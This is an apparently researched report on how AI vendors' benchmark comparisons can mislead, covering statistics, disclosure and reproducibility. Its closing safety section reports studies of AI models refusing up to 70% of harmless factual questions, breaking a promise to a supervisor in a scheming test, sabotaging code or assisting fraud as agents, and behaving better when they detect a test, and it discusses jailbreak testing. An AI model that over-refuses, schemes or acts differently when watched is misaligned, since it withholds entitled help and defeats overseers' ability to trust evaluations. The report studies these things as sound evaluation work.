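A 2017 review from Cochrane, an organization that pools medical evidence, covers many more kinds of treatment. In *Industry sponsorship and research outcome*, Lundh, Lexchin and colleagues combined 75 papers that compared studies by source of funding. Studies sponsored by a drug or device company were 1.27 times as likely as other studies to report that the product worked (95% confidence interval 1.19 to 1.37). If half of the other studies favoured a product, about 64% of the sponsored ones would. The sponsored studies were also 1.34 times as likely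 to reach a favourable overall conclusion, and their conclusions matched their results less often.

The sponsored studies were about as good as the others by the usual measures of quality, and they were better at keeping patients and doctors from knowing who received which treatment, so poor technique did not explain the difference. The bias probably came from decisions that those measures don't cover, such as what to compare the product with. For the same reason, a vendor's comparison could have 2,000 questions and blinded graders and still favour the vendor. An innocent explanation is also possible, since companies may prefer to pay for trials they expect to win.

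The 90% figure is not an estimate for AI. Anyone with the questions and access to the models can rerun many AI tests within days, whereas a drug trial takes years and few outsiders can afford to repeat one. The risk of exposure should therefore restrain AI vendors more than drug companies. But a vendor can keep training a model until it does well on a particular test, while a drug is fixed by the time its main trials begin. Drug companies must also register many of their trials publicly, which lets outsiders notice missing results, but AI vendors have no similar duty for their launch tests.

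### FrontierMath and o3

In December 2024 OpenAI announced that its unreleased o3 model could solve about 25% of FrontierMath, a mathematics test that OpenAI had paid for and had access to. No other model had solved more than about 2%.

Elliot Glazer, the lead mathematician at Epoch AI, which had created the test, wrote on Reddit that Epoch AI could not vouch for the score until it had run its own evaluation. He personally believed the score was legitimate and said OpenAI had "no incentive to lie". The economist Paul Romer, in *A Harsh Lesson About the World of Tech*, called this naive. He argued that scientists who lie about results lose their careers, but a technology company racing to dominate a market may need to mislead people only until it is too far ahead to catch. Romer's argument establishes a motive but does not show that OpenAI acted on it.

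Epoch AI planned to write 50 more problems and withhold the solutions from OpenAI, but OpenAI would receive the problem statements. Romer objected that OpenAI could pay mathematicians to solve them. He also pointed out that Epoch AI could not show the statements to other developers without OpenAI's permission. In a comparison with rivals, OpenAI would therefore be the only company able to study the problems beforehand.

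Epoch AI tested o3 when OpenAI released it in April 2025, although Romer had predicted that OpenAI would never allow an independent test. The model solved about 10% of the problems, and the gap from the 25% OpenAI reported in December is much too large to be chance. Epoch AI suggested that OpenAI might have used a more powerful harness, more computing power, or a different set of problems, since the December figure covered 180 problems and the April one 290. An OpenAI employee said the company had optimised the released version for speed and practical use.

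OpenAI's original announcement contained part of the explanation. According to BusinessGhana's *OpenAI's o3 AI model scores lower*, OpenAI's research chief, Mark Chen, had said that o3 got over 25% "in aggressive test-time compute settings", meaning that it used a lot of computing on each problem. The article calls this figure a likely upper bound. OpenAI's December chart also showed a lower score, close to the one Epoch AI later measured.

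The low score in April is weak evidence against the most serious suspicion, that OpenAI had trained o3 on the problems. A model that had memorised the solutions would probably have scored far above 10%. If the 290 problems included all the original 180, the released o3 solved at most 29 of those, or 16%. This evidence is not conclusive, because the December model was a different version.

The effect of OpenAI's interest is easier to see in what it chose to announce. It led with a result from an expensive setup that customers could not use, and compared it with the 2% scored by other companies' available models. OpenAI had its own copy of the test, so it could announce this comparison before anyone else could check it.

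### Evaluators' commercial ties

Epoch AI has taken money from both OpenAI and Google DeepMind, and it publishes scores for both companies' models. So far there is little sign that the funding has made it lenient. It published an o3 score far below OpenAI's own. In the GPQA check, its scores for GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro were 1.2 and 1.6 points lower than the developers' own, a larger shortfall than the average for the eight models. Two models are not much evidence, but leniency would have made the shortfalls smaller.

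Evaluators other than Arena also sell to the companies they rank. Scale AI helped make Humanity's Last Exam and publishes its own leaderboards. It has long sold training data to developers, and Meta bought 49% of the company in 2025. Datacurve, which runs the DeepSWE leaderboard, sells programming data for training models.

If a leaderboard's operator also sells training data that resembles its test, developers that bought the data will have an advantage over those that did not, even if the operator scores every model impartially. Readers cannot detect this from the scores alone, so the operator would have to disclose who its customers are and how it keeps its testing separate from its data sales.

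*Toward a better evaluations ecosystem* proposes that outside organizations should run all the benchmarks that vendors report in model releases. No single funder should be indispensable to an evaluator, and AI companies should have no seats on its board. These rules would make it easier for an evaluator to survive losing a customer, but its funders would all still share an interest in a test on which AI models look impressive.

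### The dispute over the clinical studies

Two clinical studies reached opposite conclusions about OpenEvidence. One, by NYU researchers, found general-purpose models better. Spichak reports that OpenEvidence accused the researchers of "a massive undisclosed conflict of interest and irredeemable methodological flaws" and asked *Nature Medicine* to retract the study and publicly apologise.

According to OpenEvidence, the researchers had asked for access to its system through software, to power an in-house medical AI that would compete with it. The company said that after it refused, "this paper coincidentally appeared". Eric Oermann, who led the study, replied that the team stood by its results and had disclosed relevant interests as the university and the journal required. He declined to comment further. Without the date of the alleged request, outsiders cannot check whether it came before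 the researchers submitted the paper on December 1, 2025.

If the accusation is true, it would be a reason to look harder at the researchers' choice of tests and criteria, but it would do little to change the MedQA scores, which come from multiple-choice questions with fixed answers. The doctors who rated the real queries were blinded, which also limits how much the researchers' preferences could influence those ratings.

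OpenEvidence, which lost in the study, has an obvious interest in discrediting it, but that does not make its technical objections wrong. A peer reviewer had also raised one of them, that general models may have seen the public tests in training. UpToDate, whose tool also lost, objected that outsiders could not reproduce the results. The researchers had published their marking scheme and some sample questions, but not the full set of queries.

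The study that OpenEvidence won had no authors who worked for the company, but OpenEvidence supplied the queries and helped collect the data, including by recruiting and paying the doctors. The authors' independence is therefore less reassuring than it sounds, since much of what could tilt a comparison happens before the analysis. Disclosure at least lets readers know which steps to examine.

### Vendors that lost their own tests

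If vendors win nearly all the tests they publish, a win is very weak evidence that the vendor's system is better. Suppose a vendor publishes a win 95% of the time when its system is better and 85% of the time when it is worse, and otherwise publishes a loss. A reader who starts out undecided should put the chance that the vendor's system is better at 0.95/(0.95 + 0.85), or 53%, after a win and at 0.05/(0.05 + 0.15), or 25%, after a loss. A published loss is much stronger evidence because it goes against the vendor's interest.

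In late 2026, Google published a comparison in which its own models lost. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis et al., 2026) tested 18 models on 544 tasks that most people find easy, such as counting the mugs in a picture. The tasks come in 136 groups of four close variants, and the main score estimates how often a model would get all four variants right four times in a row. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra came first with 92.4%, and Google's best model, Gemini 4 Neon, came third with 85.8%, just behind another OpenAI model.

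The test could have favored Google because its Gemini models generated most of the images and Gemini 3.1 Pro graded the answers. Kelly and colleagues had Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 review the answers marked wrong, and it flagged only about 3% of them as possibly correct. They report no similar review of the answers marked right, so the grader could still have been too generous to some models.

Google's task selection may have worked against its own models. Google kept only tasks that at least one of a panel of older models had failed. The final panel had three models from Google, three from Anthropic and one from OpenAI. If new models share weaknesses with older ones from the same company, this filter would make the test harder for Google's and Anthropic's models than for OpenAI's. Most of the models in the final ranking came out after Google had collected the tasks, which reduces the problem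 without removing it.

Google could also have advertised a win, because its appendix includes scores at low reasoning effort:

| Model | Score at highest effort | Average reasoning tokens | Score at low effort | Average reasoning tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 92.4% | 204 | 74.3% | 14 |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 85.8% | 9,852 | 86.8% | 787 |

At low effort Neon leads by 12.5 points, and even an unpaired test gives that lead a *p*-value of about 0.006. Astra leads by 6.6 points at the highest effort tested, which Kelly and colleagues used to rank the models, and the unpaired *p*-value there is about 0.07. Google's win at low effort would therefore have had the stronger statistical support. It would also have been misleading, because Neon did far more reasoning at "low" effort than Astra did even at its highest setting. The two companies count tokens (pieces of text, often parts of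 words) differently, but that difference is too small to explain why Neon used more than 50 times as many as Astra at low effort.

A losing result does a vendor less harm in a research paper than in a product launch, but Amazon (2026) published one in its launch announcement for Ergo, an open-weight model released on December 1. The reported results included FMR-Bench, a test based on work from Amazon's own businesses. Amazon says it keeps the data for these tasks out of training. It also marks which scores come from its own runs and which come from independent leaderboards.

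| Test | Who ran it | Ergo | Kimi K3.1 Pro | Claude Opus 5.5 | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSWE | Amazon | 74.2 | 77.9 | 71.3 | 71.2 |
| AutomationBench-AA | independent leaderboard | 70.0 | 73.3 | 69.5 | 68.5 |
| Terminal-Bench Science | Amazon | 21.3 | 35.7 | 61.2 | 67.9 |
| FMR-Bench | Amazon | 65.4 | 58.6 | 85.3 | 80.8 |

Ergo trails Opus 5.5 by 20 points on Amazon's own test. The loss matters less to Amazon than it might seem, because it is selling Ergo as a fast, cheap model with open weights, and Ergo beat every other open-weight model on that test. That win may be weaker evidence because the questions come from Amazon's own business. Kimi, also open-weight, beat Ergo on the other three tests.

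Amazon's runs also provide a small check on how it tested a rival's model, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. On DeepSWE, Amazon measured 71.2% for Astra, while OpenAI had reported 74.1%. With OpenAI's figure, Ergo's lead over Astra would shrink from 3.0 points to 0.1. But on Terminal-Bench Science, Amazon's score for Astra was 3.3 points higher than OpenAI's, though the two companies may have used different versions of the test. Because the differences go in opposite directions, they don't suggest that Amazon ran Astra badly.

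The table also shows why independent reruns are not enough. Ergo and Kimi both beat the two closed models on DeepSWE and AutomationBench, and an independent leaderboard supplied the AutomationBench scores. But on Amazon's held-out tasks, both closed models led Ergo by at least 15 points. We would expect this if the developers of the open-weight models had trained them on tasks resembling the public tests. However, the closed models led by even more on Terminal-Bench Science, which is not one of Amazon's private tests, so they may just be better at some kinds of work. Rerunning DeepSWE would not distinguish between these explanations, but running all four models on new tasks written by the same procedure might.

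## What must be released and reported so that others can check

An outsider needs the vendor's scores to recompute the statistics, and the vendor's questions to rerun the systems on the same questions. To repeat the study with new questions, the outsider needs a description of the procedure the vendor used to write the originals.

| Check | What the vendor has to release | Problems it can reveal |
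|---|---|---|
| Recomputing the statistics | each system's result on each question, any grouping of the questions, exclusions, analysis code; to recheck the marking, also the answers, reference answers and grader instructions | wrong arithmetic, a lead that chance could explain, faulty marking |
| Rerunning the systems | questions, reference answers, prompts, harness code, settings, model versions, dates, hosting services, grader model and instructions | an unfair setup, a lucky run |
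| Repeating the study with new questions | where the questions came from, the rules for sampling, writing and excluding them | training on the test, questions that favour one system |

A comparison can pass one of these checks and fail another. Recomputing a *p*-value, for example, cannot show whether the vendor configured the competing system badly.

### From two averages to one line per question

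Suppose that A's vendor publishes only the two scores, 170 and 160 right out of 200. If both systems were right on *x* questions, the other three counts follow:

only A right = 170 − *x*

only B right = 160 − *x*

both wrong = *x* − 130

No count can be negative, so *x*, the number of questions both systems got right, could be anything from 130 to 160. The two averages therefore fit 31 different tables, with exact *p*-values from 0.002 to 0.28. A's lead is statistically significant in only six of them, where only B was right on five questions or fewer. If the vendor also reports that both systems were right on 150 questions, only one table fits, and a reader can calculate the *p*-value, the confidence interval and the smallest gap the test could detect.

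The four counts are enough for one comparison of two systems on independent questions. If several questions came from each customer, a reader also needs to know which questions came from the same customer to calculate a clustered standard error. A buyer who wants to reweight the result needs to know which questions were about billing. With eight systems there are 28 pairs, each with its own four counts. It is simpler to publish a file with one line per question and one column per system, plus columns for the type of question and the customer.

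A vendor that keeps its test private can still number the questions and publish each model's mark on each one, so the fear that others will train on the test is a poor reason to publish only averages.

If the systems answered each question several times, the file should include every attempt, because an average doesn't show whether a system fails on the same questions each time. Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) gives the example of an agent that succeeds 70% of the time. It may fail on the same tasks in every run, in which case its users can learn to avoid them, or on different tasks each time.

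Publishing a model's answers also helps others check its score. On GPQA Diamond, where guessing would score 25%, Yi-34B-Chat averaged 15%. Epoch AI, which publishes logs of each answer and how its program scored it, found that the score was low because the model often failed to present its choice in the required form, and the program gave no points for those answers.

### What a rerun needs

Anthropic reported that the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 65% on GPQA Diamond. Epoch AI got an average of 55%, plus or minus 3 points, over 16 runs. Epoch AI believes different settings caused the discrepancy but could not work out which ones, because published results often omit the prompt and temperature.

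Reporting a model's exact version may not be enough for others to check a result, because the score can also depend on the company hosting the model. In *IB²*, their paper on Iterate.ai's IBIB test, Stenstrom, Vasantharajan and Sathianathan (2026) ran the same model weights through two hosting companies and got scores of 26.12 and 62.25. They later found that the first company accepted at most four images per request, although the test's standard request has thirteen. The second cut answers off at 32,768 tokens despite advertising a limit of 262,144. Each score came from a single run, but chance is unlikely to explain much of a 36-point difference. A vendor that reports only the name of an open-weight rival therefore leaves out the host, which can affect the score more than the choice of model does.

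Rerunning a test of a closed product may become impossible within weeks, because the vendor can change or withdraw the system at any time and some products have no version numbers. This makes it more important to save and publish the system's answers, which outsiders can mark again after it is gone.

### The two clinical studies as releases

Of the two studies that compared OpenEvidence with general-purpose models, the one with more vendor involvement is easier to check. Feng and colleagues published the 620 Real-POCQi questions, the systems' answers, the doctors' ratings and the analysis code. The NYU researchers did not publish their full set of real queries. Outsiders can still repeat the parts of the NYU study that used MedQA and HealthBench, which are public. But two outside experts, Adam Rodman and the MIT researcher Marzyeh Ghassemi, told Spichak that the comparison on the real queries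 was the most compelling part.

Doctors' queries can contain private details about patients, which makes them hard to publish. Feng and colleagues excluded queries that might contain such details and had Claude Opus 4.6 lightly rewrite the rest. The NYU researchers could perhaps release their queries in a similar form, though readers could not then compare the rewritten queries with the originals.

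The few doctors who completed OpenEvidence's survey may have had unusual tastes. Because the answers are published, another research group could check the results by independently recruiting doctors to rate the same answers, without access to any of the systems.

Readers can also do some checks by hand. A win for one system is a loss for another, and the study's win difference gives each of a system's three rivals equal weight, so the four systems' win differences should add up to zero. In the main analysis of accuracy they do:

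24.7 − 21.1 − 1.5 − 2.1 = 0

On the HealthBench questions, the four figures add up to −5.9. Weighting probably explains this. The study showed OpenEvidence's answers more often than the others', and the main analysis corrects for that. Anyone with the ratings and the code should be able to check whether the HealthBench analysis does too. If it does not, the general models' figures there are somewhat too low, because those models were compared with the strongest system more often than with each other. OpenEvidence's lead of 14.1 points would hardly change.

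Rerunning the whole study would be harder. Feng and colleagues could identify the version of OpenEvidence only by date, because it has no version number. Nobody outside the company can check how it drew the questions from a pool of more than seven million queries.

### When the questions are secret

Publishing questions lets outsiders check them, but it also lets developers train models on them, which will make Real-POCQi less useful as a test of new models. Iterate.ai kept IBIB's 128 tasks and the 987 checks used to mark them private. Stenstrom and colleagues released the testing procedure, example code and overall results. They acknowledge that private tests risk being unfalsifiable, since a reader who doubts a score cannot show that it is wrong.

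An outsider could follow the published procedure with new tasks, but if the ranking came out differently, nobody could tell whether the original tasks were faulty or merely different. Stenstrom and colleagues do not name the company that hosted one of the models, because its terms prohibit benchmarking, and they mark that model's row as impossible for a third party to reproduce.

FrontierMath, which Epoch AI also keeps mostly private, shows how many errors can go unnoticed in a private test. After a second review of a random sample of the problems, Epoch AI reported errors in about 1 in 20. Then, in May 2026, Epoch AI announced on its *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* page that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. The corrected version, released on June 12, addressed errors in 42% of the problems, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)*. The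 changelog lists 135 problems corrected and 12 removed, out of an original 350.

By then, vendors had been advertising FrontierMath scores for about a year and a half. Secrecy kept most mathematicians from noticing the errors, but it can't be the only reason the errors lasted so long, because Epoch AI's own reviewers had full access and still put the error rate far too low. A release therefore helps only if somebody competent spends time checking it.

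The errors seem to have distorted the scores more than the comparisons. Backlist's *FrontierMath v2 audit fixed errors in 42% of problems*, which relays Epoch AI's posts, reports that scores rose while the rankings stayed broadly similar. As with ImageNet, errors that affect every model about equally leave the order intact. A vendor's claim to have beaten a rival by a wide margin would probably still hold, even though the share of problems it claimed to have solved would be wrong.

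### Partial remedies

A third party can hold the questions and run the tests. In August 2026 NIST launched a programme that tests models on data their developers have not seen (Bordoloi, 2026, *NIST Launches AI Evaluation Program With Secure Testbed for Model Assessment*). The programme begins with image analysis, so it won't yet help a buyer of support software.

The third party has to keep the questions from all the competitors. Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* explains that OpenAI owns 300 of the problems and has the solutions to all but a holdout set of 50. If an OpenAI model scored much better on the other 250 than on the holdout set, that would suggest it had benefited from OpenAI having the solutions. But with only 50 problems held out, the standard error of the difference is 6.7 points for a model that solves about 25%, so the comparison would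 reliably detect only an inflation of about 19 points or more.

Questions can also leak during testing, because a tester has to send them to every company whose system it runs. Stenstrom and colleagues accept only hosting services that agree not to retain or collect the data.

A vendor can publish a sample of a private test. Epoch AI has released twelve FrontierMath problems, which give readers an idea of the benchmark's style and difficulty. A sample is better evidence of quality if outsiders pick it at random. If 10 of A's 200 questions had wrong reference answers, a random sample of 40 would include at least one of them about 90% of the time. If the vendor picked the 40 itself, it could avoid all ten.

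Cryptographic commitments prevent the vendor from changing the questions after outsiders have picked their sample. A hash function turns a file of any size into a short code, and finding a different file with the same code is practically impossible. The procedure has four steps:

1. Before the test, the vendor adds a long random number to each question and its reference answer, so that nobody can discover the contents by guessing.
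2. It computes a code for each question and publishes all 200 codes.
3. After the test, an outsider picks 40 of the codes at random, and the vendor reveals the questions, answers and random numbers behind them.
4. The outsider recomputes the 40 codes. If any of them differs from the published one, the vendor has changed that question.

A vendor can still commit to unfair questions. It could also commit to ten sets of questions and reveal only the set on which it won, so readers would need a public record of all its commitments.

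The vendor can also set a date for publishing the entire test. Contamination matters only if the vendor plans to reuse the questions, and a launch comparison uses them once. A's vendor could release its 200 questions on the day of the announcement, after removing customers' private details, and write new ones for the next model, though this would cost more than reusing the old set. A later date makes more sense for a test that takes mathematicians years to write, although errors may then stay hidden until most buyers are no longer interested in the models.

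### Current guidance and how far reports follow it

The most detailed official guidance is NIST's draft on benchmark evaluations, AI 800-2. NIST published it on January 30, 2026, took comments until March 31, and describes adoption as voluntary. By early December, NIST's list of announcements still showed no final version.

*NIST Seeks Public Input on Draft Best Practices* (Smith, 2026) reports that NIST's draft recommends confidence intervals or standard errors. The draft also advises evaluators to make meaningful comparisons across models and not to extend results beyond what the test covers. The Princeton University comment quotes the draft's advice to "consider reporting both aggregate statistics and item-level results". The draft treats releasing transcripts, the full records of what a system did, as an emerging practice. The Princeton researchers want NIST to make transcripts a precondition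 for evaluating agent safety. When they read transcripts from a customer-service test, they found that wrong charges and refunds were the most common violations, which the final scores did not show.

In July 2026 the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a network of government bodies from nine countries and the European Union, published guidance for outside testers that builds on the NIST draft. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* recommends a power analysis when choosing a test. It also recommends using the same criteria and the same grader for every system's answers, but allows different prompts when the aim is to measure each system's best performance. Testers who change the setup during the work are advised to record each change, the reason for it and its effect on the results. In a vendor's comparison, this record would show whether engineers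 had adjusted the prompt for A more often than the prompt for B.

*Evaluation Cards*, the project that found that most scores come from only one party, collects published results in a standard form with no compulsory fields. It flags scores for the same test that come from different setups, and records whether the developer, a third party or both together ran the test. A vendor-run comparison needs a fuller statement of interests, because the tester develops A and competes with B. The disclosure by Feng and colleagues is a good model because it lists each thing OpenEvidence did and names the people who planned and ran the analysis.

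*Evaluation Cards* also measured how complete current reporting is, using about 102,000 results for 5,816 models. For 96.5% of the combinations of model, test and metric, the record lacked at least one basic setting needed for a rerun, such as the temperature or the prompt. Where a developer and an outsider both reported a result, the developers' records contained none of these settings and the outsiders' contained 16.6%. When several organizations reported on the same metric, their scores differed by more than the project's 5% threshold in 51.9% of cases.

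These figures probably make developers look somewhat worse than they are, because a setting that a developer published in a long PDF counts as missing if nobody entered it in the database. But buyers who rely on such databases still can't see that setting. Missing settings also matter more when scores come from different experiments, as they did in many of the 40 technical reports described earlier.

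### Fixing the plan in advance

A complete release shows what the vendor did, but not what it would have done if the results had been different. For example, A's vendor might have counted refusals as wrong because it saw that B refused more often. Prespecification, which means fixing the questions, measures and analysis before seeing any results, rules this out.

Feng and colleagues fixed their main outcome and statistical analysis before analysing the data, and the statistician did not know which system was which until the analysis was finished. A's vendor could easily blind its own analysis by having someone relabel the systems X and Y. Feng and colleagues also ran many secondary analyses but treat only the *p*-values from the main one as central.

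Readers can verify a plan only if the vendor has filed a dated copy where it can't alter it. In medicine, a plan filed before the first patient enrols is good evidence that nobody has seen the results. An AI vendor can run 200 questions in an afternoon, write a plan that suits the outcome, file it and then repeat the test for publication, so a filing date before the announcement is weak evidence that the plan came first. A better plan specifies questions that do not exist yet. On June 1, for example, A's vendor could commit to using the first question from each of 200 randomly chosen customers in the week of June 8. The vendor could still choose a plan that favours A, since these are all A's customers, but it could not know the result when it filed the plan.

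*Evaluation Cards* has no field for a plan that a vendor commits to before a test. The project includes only information that is likely to appear in published documents, and leaves such commitments to separate registration systems. Vendors therefore have to link their plans to their results themselves.

### A reporting list

The list below shows what a vendor should report about a comparison, using A and B as the example. The plan and sampling details are invented, and the results are the ones used throughout the report.

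| What to report | Example |
|---|---|
| Claim | A is more accurate than B on support questions from A's customers. |
| Interests | A's vendor sells A, chose the questions, ran both systems and paid the graders. |
| Plan | Filed publicly on June 1, with no changes since. |
| Questions | 200 questions, one from each of 200 randomly chosen customers, June 8 to 14. The vendor replaced six that contained private details before either system answered. |
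| Earlier exposure | Engineers used older questions from the same product to improve A. B's exposure is unknown. |
| Systems | Exact versions, run dates, hosting services and reasoning effort for both. |
| Setup | Same tools, time limit and number of attempts. Prompts, code and a log of all adjustments are public. |
| Check on the rival | B's vendor received the setup a week before the test and suggested one change, which A's vendor made. |
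| Scoring | Two people marked every answer without knowing the system, and a third settled disagreements. Refusals count as wrong. |
| Counts | Both right 150, only A right 20, only B right 10, both wrong 20. |
| Uncertainty | A leads by 5 points, with a 95% confidence interval of −0.3 to 10.3 and an exact *p*-value of 0.10. The test could reliably detect a gap of about 7.5 points. |
| Other runs | One version of A, no other tests and no discarded runs. |
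| Files | Marks and answers for each question now, and the questions on a stated date, with codes published before the test. |
| Limits | The result does not establish that A is better, and it does not cover other companies' customers. |

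## Comparing the safety of rival systems

A's vendor may also want to advertise that A is safer than B, for example, that it is less likely to show one customer's private details to another. The statistics are the same as for accuracy, but serious failures are usually rare, so a test of ordinary size may not contain any. Safety is also difficult to test because, as the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) points out, a safety test often has to establish whether a system will misbehave when it gets the chance, while a capability test measures what it can do.

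### Why rare failures need so many trials

Suppose that a tester sends A 100 requests designed to extract private details, and A leaks nothing. If A's true failure rate is *p*, the chance of seeing no failures in *n* independent trials is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the rate at which that chance falls to 5%:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives *p* ≈ 3/*n*

With 100 trials the bound is 3%, so a company that gets 10,000 such requests a year could still have 300 leaks. The Wilson interval for the same result goes up to 3.7%, because a two-sided interval allows only a 2.5% chance of error at each end.

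Suppose that B leaks three times in its 100 trials. Fisher's exact test gives a *p*-value of 0.25, because if the systems were equally safe, all three failures would come from the same system about one time in four. McNemar's test gives the same answer if both systems received the same 100 requests. A's vendor would need B to leak six times and A not at all for either test to reach significance.

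To plan a test of two systems with failure rates *p*_A and *p*_B, the earlier power formula becomes

*n* = 2.8² × (*p*_A(1 − *p*_A) + *p*_B(1 − *p*_B))/(*p*_A − *p*_B)²

| Failure rates to tell apart | Trials per system for 80% power | Trials without a failure needed to rule out the lower rate |
|---|---|---|
| 10% and 20% | 200 | 30 |
| 1% and 2% | 2,300 | 300 |
| 0.1% and 0.2% | 23,500 | 3,000 |
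| 0.01% and 0.02% | 235,000 | 30,000 |

A gap of one percentage point is easier to detect between failure rates of 1% and 2% than between accuracies near 80%, where detecting it can take more than 10,000 questions. Safety claims still need more data because the differences that matter are smaller. Few buyers would care whether a system is 80% or 81% accurate, but a system that leaks data 2% of the time leaks twice as often as one that leaks 1% of the time.

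Giving both systems the same requests reduces the number needed only if the systems tend to fail on the same ones. If B fails on every request that A fails on, about 780 shared requests are enough to distinguish a 1% failure rate from a 2% rate. If their failures are unrelated, the test still needs about 2,300.

Showing that a system *can* fail takes much less evidence than ranking it against a rival, since one documented failure is enough. *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) describes cases in which leading models sabotaged code or assisted fraud while working as agents in experimental scenarios. Such cases can show a developer what to fix, but ranking two systems requires knowing how often each one fails.

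### Anthropic and OpenAI test each other's models

In August 2025, Anthropic and OpenAI published results from running their internal safety tests on each other's public models. OpenAI (2025) tested Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 alongside its own reasoning models, o3 and o4-mini, and its non-reasoning models, GPT-4o and GPT-4.1. Both companies relaxed some external safeguards that would have interfered with the tests.

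| OpenAI's test | Main result | Reason for caution |
|---|---|---|
| Following the developer's instructions when a user contradicts them | Claude slightly ahead of o3 | People had found the prompts by attacking OpenAI's models |
| Resisting jailbreaks, which are prompts meant to get around a model's safety training | o3 and o4-mini slightly ahead of Claude | The automatic grader made more mistakes on Claude's answers |
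| Facts recalled without web search | Claude gave fewer false answers but refused up to 70% of questions | The models would normally be able to search |
| Scheming, such as breaking a promise or lying about a task | o3 and Sonnet 4 did best, with almost no difference between the companies | Testers had built most scenarios against OpenAI's smaller reasoning models |

According to Techzine's *Anthropic and OpenAI publish joint alignment tests* (2025), no model appeared seriously misaligned in Anthropic's tests. OpenAI's o3 was the most robust, while GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and o4-mini were more willing to help with misuse. Anthropic therefore published a result in which a competitor's model came first, and OpenAI published some in which Claude did. These results carry more weight than a vendor's report that its own model won.

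OpenAI's safety tests of its own and Anthropic's models are a poor basis for ranking them. OpenAI said it was not aiming for "apples-to-apples comparisons", because it knew its own models much better and had different access to Anthropic's. It also warned against drawing sweeping conclusions or treating the tests' stressful scenarios as typical of real use.

Some of the unequal conditions worked against OpenAI. Prompts found by attacking OpenAI's models target those models' weaknesses and miss Claude's, which biases the comparison in the same way as choosing questions because one system failed them. OpenAI therefore expected Claude to do well on the conflicting instructions, and Claude's small lead there is weak evidence of which model is better.

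Making the conditions equal could also make them less realistic. OpenAI's models accept an extra level of instructions from the developer, but OpenAI left it out of the comparison because Claude had no equivalent. In one test, the model had to act as a mathematics tutor without giving away answers. With the extra level, o3 scored above 0.98 and GPT-4.1 above 0.75, which OpenAI describes as evidence that such instructions work in real products. As with harnesses, the decision to include these instructions depends on whether the claim is about complete products or the underlying models.

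In the jailbreak test, a few grading errors can change a model's score substantially. OpenAI used 60 forbidden questions in about 20 variations each, such as translations or added distractions, or roughly 1,200 attempts. The main score covers only the 10% of attempts with the most harmful answers, or about 120. If a model never gives a harmful answer but the grader wrongly marks 5% of its answers as fully harmful, those 60 answers will all be among the 120, and the model will score 0.5 out of 1.

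OpenAI's staff read many of the answers marked as failures and concluded that grader errors explained most of the apparent difference between Claude and OpenAI's reasoning models. In one example, a landlord asked how to turn away tenants with babies or disabilities without openly breaking the law. The grader passed Sonnet 4's blunt refusal but failed Opus 4's answer, which described lawful screening criteria and the duties that fair housing law imposes. Despite the errors, GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 were still clearly less resistant, and VentureBeat reports that both companies found reasoning models harder to jailbreak than ordinary chat models.

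The 1,200 attempts also provide less information than 1,200 unrelated requests would. If results for variations of the same question have a correlation of 0.3, the attempts are equivalent to about 180 independent trials under the earlier formula for grouped items. For a model with no failures, the upper bound on the failure rate would then rise from 0.25% to roughly 1.7%.

The scheming test had even fewer groups, with 13 scenarios that each model went through 100 times. In one of them, the agent has to promise a supervisor not to use a restricted tool, and then finds that the tool would give a much better outcome. A model that breaks its promise 1% of the time has a 37% chance of keeping it in all 100 runs. More runs would reduce that uncertainty, but not the uncertainty from having only 13 scenarios. A model that never schemed in any of the 13 might still scheme in up to 21% of similar scenarios.

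### What counts as a failure

OpenAI chose its 60 questions to cover things its own policies prohibit, so a rival with different policies can fail the test while behaving as its developer intended. For example, when asked which tactics for promoting racism had worked in the past, both Claude models listed measures such as segregation laws and propaganda, and said the information was for understanding history. OpenAI presents these answers as failures, but a history teacher might consider them acceptable.

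Sometimes a model fails a test because it chose the safer behaviour. In another test, the models were instructed to speak only in poems, and a user then described a friend's severe allergic reaction. Every model dropped the poetry and gave direct medical advice. They all failed the item for breaking the instructions, although OpenAI considered their behaviour right.

Experts also disagree about harm. For *Between Rigor and Reality*, Li, Tang and colleagues (2026) interviewed five people who build safety benchmarks. One, who worked on mental health, said that even clinical psychiatrists struggled to agree on what was harmful, and that his team had needed group training and several rounds of marking. Another thought such disagreement reflects real cultural differences, which a benchmark should represent rather than remove. If a vendor recruits raters who share its view of harm, their close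 agreement will make the test look more objective than it is.

Refusals also make safety hard to compare, because a system that refuses everything never gives a harmful or false answer. In OpenAI's tests of factual recall, Claude often declined to answer and so had a very low rate of false answers, but o3 gave more than twice as many fully correct answers on questions about people. On a second set of factual questions, the ratio of correct to incorrect answers was about the same for o3 and the Claude models, so much of the difference came from how often each model answered.

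A vendor should report how often each system refuses harmless requests alongside how often it helps with harmful ones, because it could otherwise advertise only the favorable result. Anthropic reports both in its summary of safety tests for Claude Opus 5.5, which it released in September 2026. When working as an agent without its production safeguards, the model helped with legitimate security tasks at the highest rate of any model tested, but also refused malicious requests at the lowest rate.

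### Systems that recognise the test or have trained for it

A system may behave better when it detects that it is being tested. Suppose that systems A and B both leak private details in 2% of real conversations, but never when they detect a test. If A detects half of the test conversations and B detects none, A's measured rate will be 1% and B's 2%. A comparison with 2,300 test conversations per system would probably find a significant difference between two equally unsafe systems.

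It seems to be common for models to recognise that they are being tested. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that Anthropic looked for this awareness in its automated safety audits, using tools that read a model's internal states. In 43% of the transcripts for Claude Mythos 5.2, the readings linked awareness of being tested to a concrete choice the model made, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier models. The post criticises Anthropic for giving little or no estimate of how much this awareness changes the model's behaviour, or in which direction. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists as a limitation that such awareness may be more common than the company believes.

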